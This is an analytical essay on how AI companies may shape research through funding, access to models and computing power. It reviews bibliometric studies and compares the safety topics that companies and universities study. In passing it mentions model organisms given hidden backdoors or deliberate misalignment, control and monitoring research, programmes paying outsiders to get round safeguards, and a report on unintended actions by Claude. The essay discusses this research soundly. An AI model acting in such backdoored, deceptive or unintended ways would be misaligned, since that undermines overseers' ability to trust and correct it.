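Selection can distort the answer to a question that everyone is studying. A funder can also use *distraction*, which means paying for sound research on other causes of a harm and so drawing attention away from its own product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes both strategies and argues that technology companies already use them.

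Their historical examples include tobacco companies, which promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and the research was worth doing, but it also gave the public something other than cigarettes to blame. A company can do this without funding anyone. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) model how the tobacco industry promoted independent studies that happened to support its position.

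Distraction works even on people who reason perfectly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a social network's ranking algorithm makes its users more hostile and, independently, a 40% chance that the users' own choices do. She then learns that hostility has risen and that at least one of the two is responsible. Her confidence that the algorithm contributed should rise to 79% (0.6 / 0.76). If a good study then establishes that users' choices contributed, her confidence should fall back to 60%, because the algorithm is no longer needed to explain the rise. But if the company pays for studies of users and nobody can study the algorithm, she will only get evidence that moves her away from blaming the algorithm.

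Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar case in technology. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than the algorithm for polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. This work treats misinformation mainly as a problem of user behaviour.

The paper is an argument that infers the companies' motives from the pattern of research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) does report that industry-linked studies are biased in their choice of topic, but money may not be the cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms have given outside researchers some data on users and hardly any on their algorithms, so even academics with no company funding have mostly studied users.

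### A company that believes in what it funds

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported it from the start. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the company's chief executive said this work had "no commercial value" for about four years, and that Anthropic published all of it as a public good. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei urges academics to join the field, and writes that Anthropic invests in interpretability start-ups and will try to gain a commercial advantage from the research.

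Suppose an AI company with sincere motives starts paying university groups to do interpretability research. Selection would still happen, because the funding rule in Holman and Bruner's model does not depend on the funder's motives. The funded groups would publish more and train more students, and interpretability would grow relative to other approaches, such as tests of a model's behaviour alone.

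That would bias the field's conclusions in the company's favour only if interpretability tended to give reassuring answers, and it doesn't obviously do so. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several of the other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The field might still end up with too much interpretability research. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes the AI safety researcher Sayash Kapoor, who calls interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. If he is right, a funder who sincerely but mistakenly thinks it essential could lead academics to neglect more useful work.

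Interpretability research is harder to call a distraction, since it examines the company's own product. A closer comparison is with cigarette filters, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues list among the partial remedies that industries have oversold. Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years, and argued that it made no sense to require such tests while the methods were immature. A government that accepted this argument might wait a long time before requiring them. But Amodei also wanted a law to make companies disclose their safety practices. He is unlikely to have been trying to lull regulators, since he warned that AI might advance too fast for interpretability to keep up.

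Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted effort from fully explaining how models work towards uses that could help within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes are some evidence that the companies are sincere, because a company that wanted only a distraction would have little reason to care whether the research was useful. But they could be awkward for academics, because a doctoral student who spent five years learning to reverse-engineer models will probably keep using those methods, and teach them to students, after the companies have moved on.

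### Do AI companies want faults found?

Companies could bias AI safety research simply by choosing which researchers to support. Researchers disagree about how to test a model, companies can choose whom to help, and extra computing power lets the chosen groups run many more experiments. It is less clear whether companies favour methods that find nothing wrong.

Unlike the drug companies, which could not repair a drug that killed people, an AI company can often fix a fault by retraining the model or adding a filter, so it gains from hearing about faults early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a programme with hundreds of participants that pays outsiders to find ways round the company's safeguards. Anthropic also publishes some unflattering findings of its own, such as a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, which its *Alignment* page announced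 in October 2026. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies commercial reasons for companies to do safety research in general, which can protect their reputation, help them comply with regulations and make their products more useful.

Holman makes a related criticism of his own discipline. He argues that philosophers who study industry funding have concentrated on regulated products, where profit and truth often diverge, and have largely ignored work such as oil exploration, where a company loses money if its science is wrong.

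AI companies seem to have mixed interests in safety research. A company benefits from a method that finds a weakness it can fix, but much less from one that shows that no safeguard will hold or that the company should withdraw a profitable model. Funding would then favour methods that find fixable faults, and the field could report many faults while underrating those that can't be fixed.

Competition may weaken the effect. The drug companies all gained from counting heartbeats, but an AI company might pay for a method that exposes flaws in a rival's model, and a company that markets itself on safety might prefer alarming results. The influence of sponsors with opposite preferences would partly cancel out, except on questions where the whole industry wants the same answer, such as whether anyone can make very advanced models safe enough to sell.

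Selection also matters more for some claims than for others. Doctors have to pool many patients and studies to learn whether a drug raises the death rate, so a surplus of studies with a weak method can hide the danger. In contrast, a single reproducible way around a model's safeguards proves that the weakness exists, however many other studies missed it. Selection has little effect on such findings, provided that someone independent has enough access to look for them. A claim that a model is safe is much more vulnerable because it rests on many tests that found nothing, and a sponsor can add to them by funding researchers whose methods seldom find anything.

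## What publication records show about company money in AI

In Holman and Bruner's model, a company biases a field by choosing whose work to fund. If a real AI company did this, published papers would show traces of it, because authors list their employers and often thank their funders. A *bibliometric study* counts and links publications, authors, funders and citations, so it can estimate how many papers companies pay for, what those papers are about and who cites them. It cannot show what researchers would have studied without the money. Most of these studies cover AI as a whole or AI research on human language, and safety is a small part of both.

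### Employers and acknowledgements

Many studies look at where a paper's authors work. This is easy to check, but it misses university professors with company grants and can miss people with two jobs who list only the university. It also counts research that companies do in their own laboratories, which is different from paying academics.

Other studies use the acknowledgements, where authors name their funders. This method identifies a professor's grant only if she mentions it. Some authors forget, and others may not think of free computing as funding. Company employees have little reason to acknowledge their salaries as funding, so a paper by Google staff can appear unfunded.

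In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) examined author affiliations and acknowledgements in 10,772 papers from three large conferences between 2015 and 2019. Among papers whose authors all listed academic affiliations, roughly 15–20% named a company in the acknowledgements, which a count of affiliations alone would have missed. However, the search looked for company names, so it may also have counted papers whose authors thanked someone at Google for comments.

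Counting papers with company authors and counting papers that acknowledge company funding can give very different results for the same field. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing and found that 44 had at least one company author. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) relied on acknowledgements and found company funding in only 11% of language papers from 2018 to 2022. Both figures could be right, since many company authors work with academics without giving them a grant.

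### How many papers companies fund

Gnewuch and colleagues analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using data from Scopus, a large database that extracts funders' names from acknowledgements. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences, is missing because they could not find it in the database. One person manually checked every funder with more than ten papers, and software compared the remaining names with the companies already found. Although the paper's title refers to "Big Tech", they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company.

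Companies funded 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The rest had no recorded funder. The company share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

Some of that climb may come from better record-keeping. Hagendorff and Meding searched the papers themselves and found no significant trend in company acknowledgements between 2015 and 2019, when the share in Scopus was rising fast. But they searched only papers whose authors were all academics. The share of papers that academics wrote with company staff was growing by 3.6 percentage points a year, and these papers could account for some of the difference.

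Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that the fall after 2020 occurred because companies were moving away from conferences and releasing reports on their own websites. This could explain why companies submit fewer papers, but it is a weaker explanation for why fewer authors acknowledge company funding.

Their data also stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Only 15.3% of those papers list a funder. Of these, 85.5% list a government funder, 29.3% a company and 10.3% a foundation, and some list more than one. In Gnewuch and colleagues' data, companies funded 16% of the papers with a recorded funder. Company money may therefore be more common in work on large models,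 but so few of the foundation model papers list a funder that the comparison is unreliable.

### How large is the citation gap?

The citation counts in Gnewuch and colleagues' data differ widely by type of funder.

| Recorded funder | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
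| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The typical company-funded paper gets about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. In their abstract, Gnewuch and colleagues report a larger gap in the share of papers with high citation rates, which was 12% for company-funded papers, 4% for papers with other funding and 2% for unfunded papers.

These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers: 570 / 4,801 = 12%, 893 / 25,190 = 4% and 380 / 19,820 = 2%. The h-index is the largest number h for which a group has h papers with at least h citations each. This method sets a different standard for each group, because a publicly funded paper needs 893 citations to count as highly cited and a company-funded paper needs only 570. The ratio also falls as a group grows. If a group doubled in size by adding an exact copy of itself, its h-index would less than double, so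 its share of "highly cited" papers would drop even though its papers were cited just as often.

A fairer comparison would apply the same citation threshold to all papers. As a rough guide, suppose the share of papers that reach a given number of citations halves each time that number doubles. Then 5% to 6% of publicly funded papers would have reached 570 citations, and the companies' lead over public funders would shrink from threefold to about twofold, in line with the medians. Their lead over papers with no recorded funder would grow, because those papers needed only 380 citations to count.

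Another of the paper's statistics is wrong. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citations. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is 1.8%, which makes funding a very weak predictor of how often a paper will be cited. The medians can still differ twofold because citation counts vary enormously within every group.

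The citation gap does not show that company money makes papers better or more visible, because companies may choose researchers who are already successful or favour popular topics. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) tested the effect of topics, though it identified companies by authors' employers rather than by funding. Its estimates imply that a paper with a company author gets about 2.5 times as many citations as another paper from the same year with a similar number of authors. Accounting for topics reduces this to about 2.1 times, so popular topics explain only a small part of the gap. The study did not account for how well known the authors already were.

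*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) also found that papers with company authors attract more citations. It mentions an earlier analysis of 15,000 articles from 2004 to 2016 that found no such advantage, so the advantage may be fairly recent.

### Do AI researchers prefer company-funded work?

Gnewuch and colleagues also devised a Citation Preference Ratio, which compares the citations a group of papers receives from AI research with what it would receive if citations were spread evenly:

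CPR(f) = C(f) / E(f), where E(f) = C × N(f) / N

C(f) is the number of citations to papers with funding type f, and C is the number to all papers. N(f) and N are the matching numbers of papers. The ratio is the group's share of citations, C(f)/C, divided by its share of papers, N(f)/N. If companies fund 10% of papers and those papers receive 12% of the citations, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that AI researchers cite the group more than its size would suggest.

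The ratio for company-funded papers passed 1 in 2021 and kept rising. Papers with no recorded funder had a higher ratio until 2022, even though they have by far the fewest citations in the table. Missing records are one possible reason. The citation network reaches beyond the ten conferences, so it may include famous papers that companies' own staff wrote without naming a funder. Some of the most influential company research could then be counted as unfunded.

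The paper's title also describes company-funded work as more insular. Gnewuch and colleagues compared the share of citations that company-funded papers give to other company-funded papers with the average share across all three funding groups. The company-funded share was only 2 percentage points higher. The equivalent gap for citations within a group was larger for publicly funded papers and for papers with no recorded funder. Citations to company-funded work rose in every group between 2018 and 2022, and slightly faster in publicly funded papers (44%) than in company-funded ones (41%).

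Company-funded papers also cite slightly newer work. The papers they cite are 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 years for publicly funded papers and about 5 years for papers with no recorded funder.

The fields that papers cite are almost as similar across funding groups. Company-funded papers send 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for papers with no recorded funder. In every group, eight of the ten fields belong to computer science. Gnewuch and colleagues interpret the higher concentration in company-funded papers as lower diversity, but the gap of 2 percentage points between company-funded and publicly funded papers is too small to cause much concern.

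### Is company research narrower?

Klinger and colleagues measured diversity directly, by looking at what papers were about. They took AI papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, up to August 2020. An algorithm grouped words that tend to appear together into topics and worked out the mix of topics in each paper. Klinger and colleagues then calculated diversity in several ways. One was the Rao-Stirling index, which is large when research is spread evenly over topics that have little in common:

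D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Diversity is the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over every pair of topics. Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on the two topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is greater when they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose half of a laboratory's work is on computer vision and half on formal logic, and the distance between these topics is 0.9. Its diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. If vision grows to 90% of the work, diversity falls to 0.081. If the laboratory instead keeps its even split but replaces logic with a topic closer to vision, at a distance of 0.3, diversity falls to 0.075.

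By this index, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying around 2017. Papers with a company author were less diverse than the rest on every measure. They concentrated on language, vision, search and advertising, and on the computing systems that deep learning needs. Deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on big datasets, dominated the field by then. Academics worked relatively more on health and older AI methods.

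The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions in 18 versions of a statistical model. Companies' research was narrower in 15 versions, but the difference was significant at the usual 5% level in only five. The paper's table marks all 18 results as at least weakly significant, which must be a mistake, because several of the estimates are smaller than their margins of error.

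MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the institutions with the narrowest AI research, along with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates were very uncertain. These four universities also collaborate with companies more than almost any others. They may have picked up the companies' interests, or the companies may have sought out universities that already shared them. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and cannot establish cause and effect.

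Newer evidence suggests the field has kept narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much the content of papers differs within each discipline. Diversity in computer science has fallen almost in a straight line, while physics and mathematics have barely changed. Stock phrases can distort such measures, however. Removing 105 of them eliminated much of the apparent decline in health research.

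### Research on company-made models

Researchers can also depend on a company that gives them no money, because they need its models, data or computing power. Funding records don't show this *dependence on access*, but the methods sections of papers can give some idea of how common it is.

Aitken and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 language papers they sampled used a pretrained model, meaning one already trained on large amounts of data. Companies had produced nearly all of these models. Purely academic papers and papers with company authors used them at the same rate, 86%.

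Aitken and colleagues' best-known claim is that language researchers rely on companies' models, datasets and earlier results at least three times as often as expected. The expected figure was 13.3%, the share of all language papers from 2022 with a company author. But in their own sample, which came from a prestigious conference, 44% of papers had a company author. Researchers at such conferences mostly cite other prominent work, so it is much less surprising that companies produced most of what they relied on. Aitken and colleagues say their figures don't prove that companies have captured the field.

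In the largest count, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list every AI model that appeared in 74,029 papers on language processing. Since 2023, 47.8% of papers have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which outsiders can run only through the company's service. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of those papers. Slightly more papers, 53.6%, have used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and many have used both kinds. Most open-weight models also come from companies, and Meta's appear in about two-thirds of the papers that use open-weight models.

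Open-weight models make researchers much less dependent on the companies that build them. Meta can stop releasing new models, but it cannot take back the ones already on a university's computers. The maker of a closed model keeps control over access to it. Of the papers that used closed models, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its maker had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that no longer ran. For 1,348 papers, every closed model from the three companies was no longer available, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Companies also decide which requests their models refuse. Dong and colleagues point out that filters against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse can also block legitimate scientists.

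A paper can use a model without depending on it. Some papers study GPT-4 itself, and others include it as one comparison among many. A better test of dependence would be whether the researchers could have answered their question with another company's model or an open one, but Dong and colleagues' data can't show that.

### Computing power

Academics use company-made models partly because they can't afford to train their own. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing power available to them. Respondents typically had between one and eight GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for a few days at a time. Most (85%) had no money for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their university's computers at 3 out of 5 or lower. Only 17% trained language or image models from scratch, and those models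 were all small.

Khandelwal and colleagues also found that, with careful tuning, four high-end GPUs could train a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in 18 days. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days. Frontier models are far larger. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies made nearly 90% of the most notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none that came from a university.

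The gap is harder to see in published papers. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per paper and no strong difference between academia and industry in the number used. But when Hao and colleagues measured total processing speed, companies dominated the top of the range. This fits with *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which measured computing power as the number of GPUs multiplied by the speed of each. It found that papers with company authors reported more computing power, even after accounting for topic, year and conference. Companies may therefore be more likely to have better chips than to have more of them.

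Papers that used much more computing power received only modestly more citations. The fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84–90% of the reported total, but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. These numbers are approximate because many papers don't report their equipment.

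Computing power probably affects which topics academics choose more than whether their papers are influential. Chen and colleagues found that researchers used the most powerful equipment for papers on AI agents, computer code and language modelling, and much less of it for papers on grammar or sentiment. An academic with four GPUs can write an influential paper, but will probably choose a question that needs no more than four GPUs or study a model that a company has already trained.

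### Company influence or one technique's success?

AI research may have narrowed because companies pulled it towards their interests, or because one technique worked so well that nearly everyone adopted it. The speed of the change favours the second explanation. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that large language models went from almost nothing to the largest topic at AI conferences within three years. They became a leading topic even at a computer vision conference that had no papers about them before 2020. Companies fund around a tenth of papers, so their money is unlikely to have moved so many researchers so quickly.

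In Gnewuch and colleagues' data, publicly funded and company-funded papers were almost equally concentrated. If funding were the main cause of this concentration, the publicly funded papers should have stayed much broader. Researchers have good reasons to adopt whatever methods work, since these bring them results and citations. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model in which researchers join the dominant technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. They also acknowledge that some diversity may be worthless because it comes from academics who lack the skills or equipment to adopt a better method.

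But a technique's success also depends on the data and hardware available. Klinger and colleagues point out that researchers had worked out many of deep learning's main ideas by the 1980s, but it took off only in the 2010s, when large datasets and fast GPUs, originally made for video games, had become available. Once it was ahead, companies spent heavily on chips, data and free software for it, which made it cheaper to use and other techniques less attractive. Companies may also have been quicker than academics to see what would work. Hagendorff and Meding found that company papers took up two trending topics about two years before academic papers did.

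This kind of influence would hardly appear in a comparison of funders, because a free model is just as useful to a researcher with a government grant as to one with company money. The similarity between the groups is therefore good evidence that company grants did not cause most of the narrowing, but it does little to rule out other kinds of company influence. Most likely, language models would have taken over much of the field anyway, and companies had more effect on which models academics study and how large those models are.

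Klinger and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to follow researchers who begin working with companies and see whether their topics change. Another test is to see what happens when a company retires a closed model that many academics use. Some will switch to a different model and continue with the same question, while others may have to drop the question. Counting those who drop it would show how far access to one company's product had determined what academics studied.

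## Which safety questions companies and universities study

Most of these counts cover AI research as a whole, so they reveal little about who studies which safety questions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares companies and universities on safety directly. They conclude that companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release and neglect the problems that appear once people use them. Their numbers support the weaker claim that both sectors publish very little on these problems and companies publish slightly less.

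### How the comparison worked

Strauss and colleagues studied generative AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that mentioned terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research, including research blog posts, from the companies' websites. They collected 9,439 papers in total.

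They found the safety papers in three steps.

1. A keyword filter kept any paper that used a word from a long list. The list included "safety" and "bias", but also "control", "testing" and "evaluation". This removed about half the papers.
2. An OpenAI language model judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability. It rejected about two-thirds of them, leaving 1,178.
3. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy, the safety of AI agents, or risks after release.

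For most of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half of the paper and half of its citations.

| Credit divided among institutions | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations to those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
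| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Safety and reliability as a share of papers | 16% | 12% |

Companies devote a larger share of their published work to safety than universities do. The paper gives different totals in different places, which put the share at 16–20% for companies and 12–14% for universities.

The six universities wrote 63% of the safety papers, but companies appear to dominate safety research when it is measured by citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more safety citations than any of the universities. Google DeepMind is the only company that also published more safety papers than every university.

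Citation totals can also depend on a few papers. The dataset accidentally left out the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. Citations are a poor guide to what most researchers work on, though they are still a reasonable measure of influence, since a famous company paper can set the agenda for hundreds of academics.

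Sorting papers by employer works fairly well because companies and universities write few papers together. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between them, and *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that academic and company researchers still collaborate on AI preprints far less than they would if they chose co-authors at random.

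### Before and after release

Company safety papers are mostly about alignment and testing, and both subjects have grown quickly. Universities do much more of the work on ethics and bias, such as checking whether a model that screens job applicants discriminates against women. Companies have published little on risks that arise after a model is released.

That category is too small, however. Its definition includes sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users) and persuasion, but the classifier put several well-cited papers on these subjects under alignment or other headings. The alignment total therefore includes some of the work that companies supposedly neglect. To address this, Strauss and colleagues separately searched all the generative AI papers for keywords on high-risk subjects. The last two columns below divide the counts from that search by each sector's total.

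| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, addiction and sycophancy | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
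| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Together these subjects account for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The whole gap comes from medicine and misinformation. Without them, the totals are about 3.5% for companies and 3.2% for universities. Accuracy makes up twice as large a share of company papers as of university papers, which is unsurprising, since customers notice when a chatbot invents facts.

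The search also counted many papers unrelated to risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers qualified as safety research. Many of the others probably just apply language models to clinical notes or financial news. Several of the counts are so small that a few more papers would change the comparison. But some subjects are clearly neglected. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either sector on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.AI over teenagers who formed romantic attachments to its bots.

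Published papers are also an incomplete record of what companies study. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Companies also use feedback from users to revise their models without writing a paper about it.

The AI Disclosures Project produced the study with funding from three foundations. In the paper, the project recommends that companies share data on how people use their models, which may explain why it emphasises the companies' 4% more than the universities' 6%.

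### Language models as classifiers

A language model can sort thousands of abstracts by topic in an afternoon. Unlike a keyword search, it can distinguish papers on AI control from papers on controlling robot arms. But if companies and universities describe the same work differently, its errors can make them appear to study different topics. Suppose a company and a university each publish 20 papers on sycophancy, and in the abstracts the company describes it as a failure of alignment while the university describes it as a harm to users. A classifier that follows the wording will count the company's papers as alignment research and the university's as research on social harm.

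Strauss and colleagues don't report how often the classifier agreed with human readers. They also call the model o3-mini in some places and GPT-4o-mini or o4-mini in others, which would make the work hard to repeat. When they used two other models to estimate the share of testing papers that dealt substantively with deployed systems, the estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%. Both models left many papers unclassified, and Claude moved most of these into the pre-release group "when pushed".

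Safety papers would probably still make up a larger share of company papers than of university papers even if the classifier had made a fair number of errors. The four-point gap would disappear only if the classifier had wrongly accepted almost 70 of the companies' 255 safety papers and none of the universities'. The division into eight categories is less reliable, because many papers fit two of them and the model had to choose one.

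The definition of safety may matter as much as the classifier. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model, and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. They ran experiments to validate this method. When they sorted the 6,442 papers by keyword, about 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and the rest both.

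Roytburg and Miller found about as much ethics research as safety research in the conference papers, but did not separate companies from universities. Strauss and colleagues, who did, count ethics as part of safety. Because universities do more of the ethics research, a narrower definition of safety without ethics would lower the universities' safety share more than the companies'.

### Three predictions from 2024

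In an earlier survey, Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which questions companies would leave to others. They reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by hand, using a language model only as a check, and found work on nine approaches. Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness to unusual inputs for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. The other five approaches accounted for 11 papers in total.

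Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm the survey by Delaney and colleagues. However, Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on deployed systems, so their survey can't confirm that companies neglect problems after release.

Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected. The first was *model organisms of misalignment*, which are AI models that researchers give a fault, such as a habit of deceiving people, so that they can study it. Delaney and colleagues found one paper on this. They thought the work could bring companies bad publicity and encourage regulation. It could also increase a company's legal liability, since the company would know how its products might fail. They added that Anthropic, which had pioneered the method, might continue anyway.

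Anthropic continued to work with model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, partly by checking whether it helped AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used several model organisms, including models with hidden backdoors, during an Anthropic fellowship. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wrote in 2025 that building such models can make sense. Delaney and colleagues seem to have underestimated how useful model organisms would be, because researchers need a model whose fault is already known to find out whether an auditing tool works.

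The prediction about *multi-agent safety*, the study of risks from interactions between AI systems, has proved only partly right. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it, but warned that their search had missed relevant work at DeepMind. They expected progress to be slow because it is hard to say which company is to blame when several companies' systems cause an accident together. Strauss and colleagues still found very little company research on the safety of agents up to March 2025. In 2026, however, Google DeepMind helped to fund the academic call on interacting agents, so it is evidently interested in the problem, even if it pays others to do some of the work.

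*Safety by design* has probably stayed neglected. It means building AI with new methods that are safer from the start, for example by proving mathematically that a system's risk is below some limit. Such work takes years and may produce less capable systems, so companies have little commercial reason to do it. ARIA, however, had already committed £59 million to one version of the idea. The evidence for continued neglect is limited because Strauss and colleagues had no category for this work.

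Delaney and colleagues more accurately predicted growth in research on *control*, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to. They found no company papers on control, but thought companies would take an interest if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was listing low-compute monitors for control among its research directions.

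### What academics study and what companies use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 59 academic papers with 21 AI agent products in use, such as Claude Code and Cursor. Most of the products have the user approve risky actions, set boundaries or write rules. None uses "intent anchoring", in which software checks each action against the user's original request, or "trust labelling", in which users mark which data the agent may rely on.

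Wang and colleagues say academics study the two unused methods, trust labelling and intent anchoring, the most. But their own table lists eight papers on trust labelling and five on intent anchoring, compared with 13 on rules written by users, which 14 of the 21 systems rely on. In total, 22 papers cover methods that companies use and 13 cover methods that they don't. There is still a mismatch, because 15 systems depend on user approval and only five papers study it. But some academic work on unused methods is worthwhile, because universities are supposed to try things that no company is ready to sell.

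### Why the sectors differ

Strauss and colleagues favour *commercial interest* as the explanation. Companies gain from research that makes models more useful, such as training on human feedback, which also improves safety. Research showing that a chatbot manipulates lonely people could lead to lawsuits. Some of the experts Bo and colleagues interviewed similarly worried about whether industry research is neutral. Companies also publish relatively heavily on accuracy, which fits this explanation well because a more accurate model is a better product.

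Access to usage data explains why academics publish so little research on deployed models much better than it explains the companies' choices. Companies can see what millions of users ask and how the model replies, while academics mostly have public incident reports and a few old collections of conversations. If access determined who studied what, companies would publish most of the research on deployed models.

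*Comparative advantage* could produce the same division even if everyone had good motives. Suppose that in a year a company team can write either eight alignment papers or four studies of AI in hospitals, while a university team can write either one alignment paper or two hospital studies. The company is better at both. But it gives up two alignment papers for each hospital study it writes, while the university gives up only half of one, so the two teams will produce more if the company leaves hospitals to the university. Many universities have medical schools, which may be why they lead on medicine.

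This explanation fits interpretability less well. Delaney and colleagues thought the subject suited academics because it doesn't require the largest models and leads to publishable papers. Yet interpretability made up almost a quarter of companies' safety output, and most of that interpretability work came from Anthropic.

Strauss and colleagues also blame companies' choice of safety questions partly on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms, though they say it has spread to academic centres at Berkeley and Stanford as well.

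The best way to tell whether companies choose safety questions out of commercial interest or comparative advantage would be to look at what they publish from their own usage data. They could use the same logs to study whether a chatbot helps people write faster and whether lonely users come to depend on it. Companies should publish flattering and embarrassing results about equally often if comparative advantage is the main reason, but leave many of the embarrassing ones unpublished if commercial interest is. A company could test the role of access by giving its data to outside researchers. A surge of academic papers on deployed models would show that lack of data had been holding academics back.

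At least one company does research on its deployed models. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. In March 2026 the team published a study in which nearly 81,000 users described their hopes and fears about AI, and Anthropic has released a dataset for outside researchers. But Anthropic decides what goes into the dataset, and outsiders can't see which studies it started and never published. A public register that listed each study before its results were known would reveal the unpublished ones.

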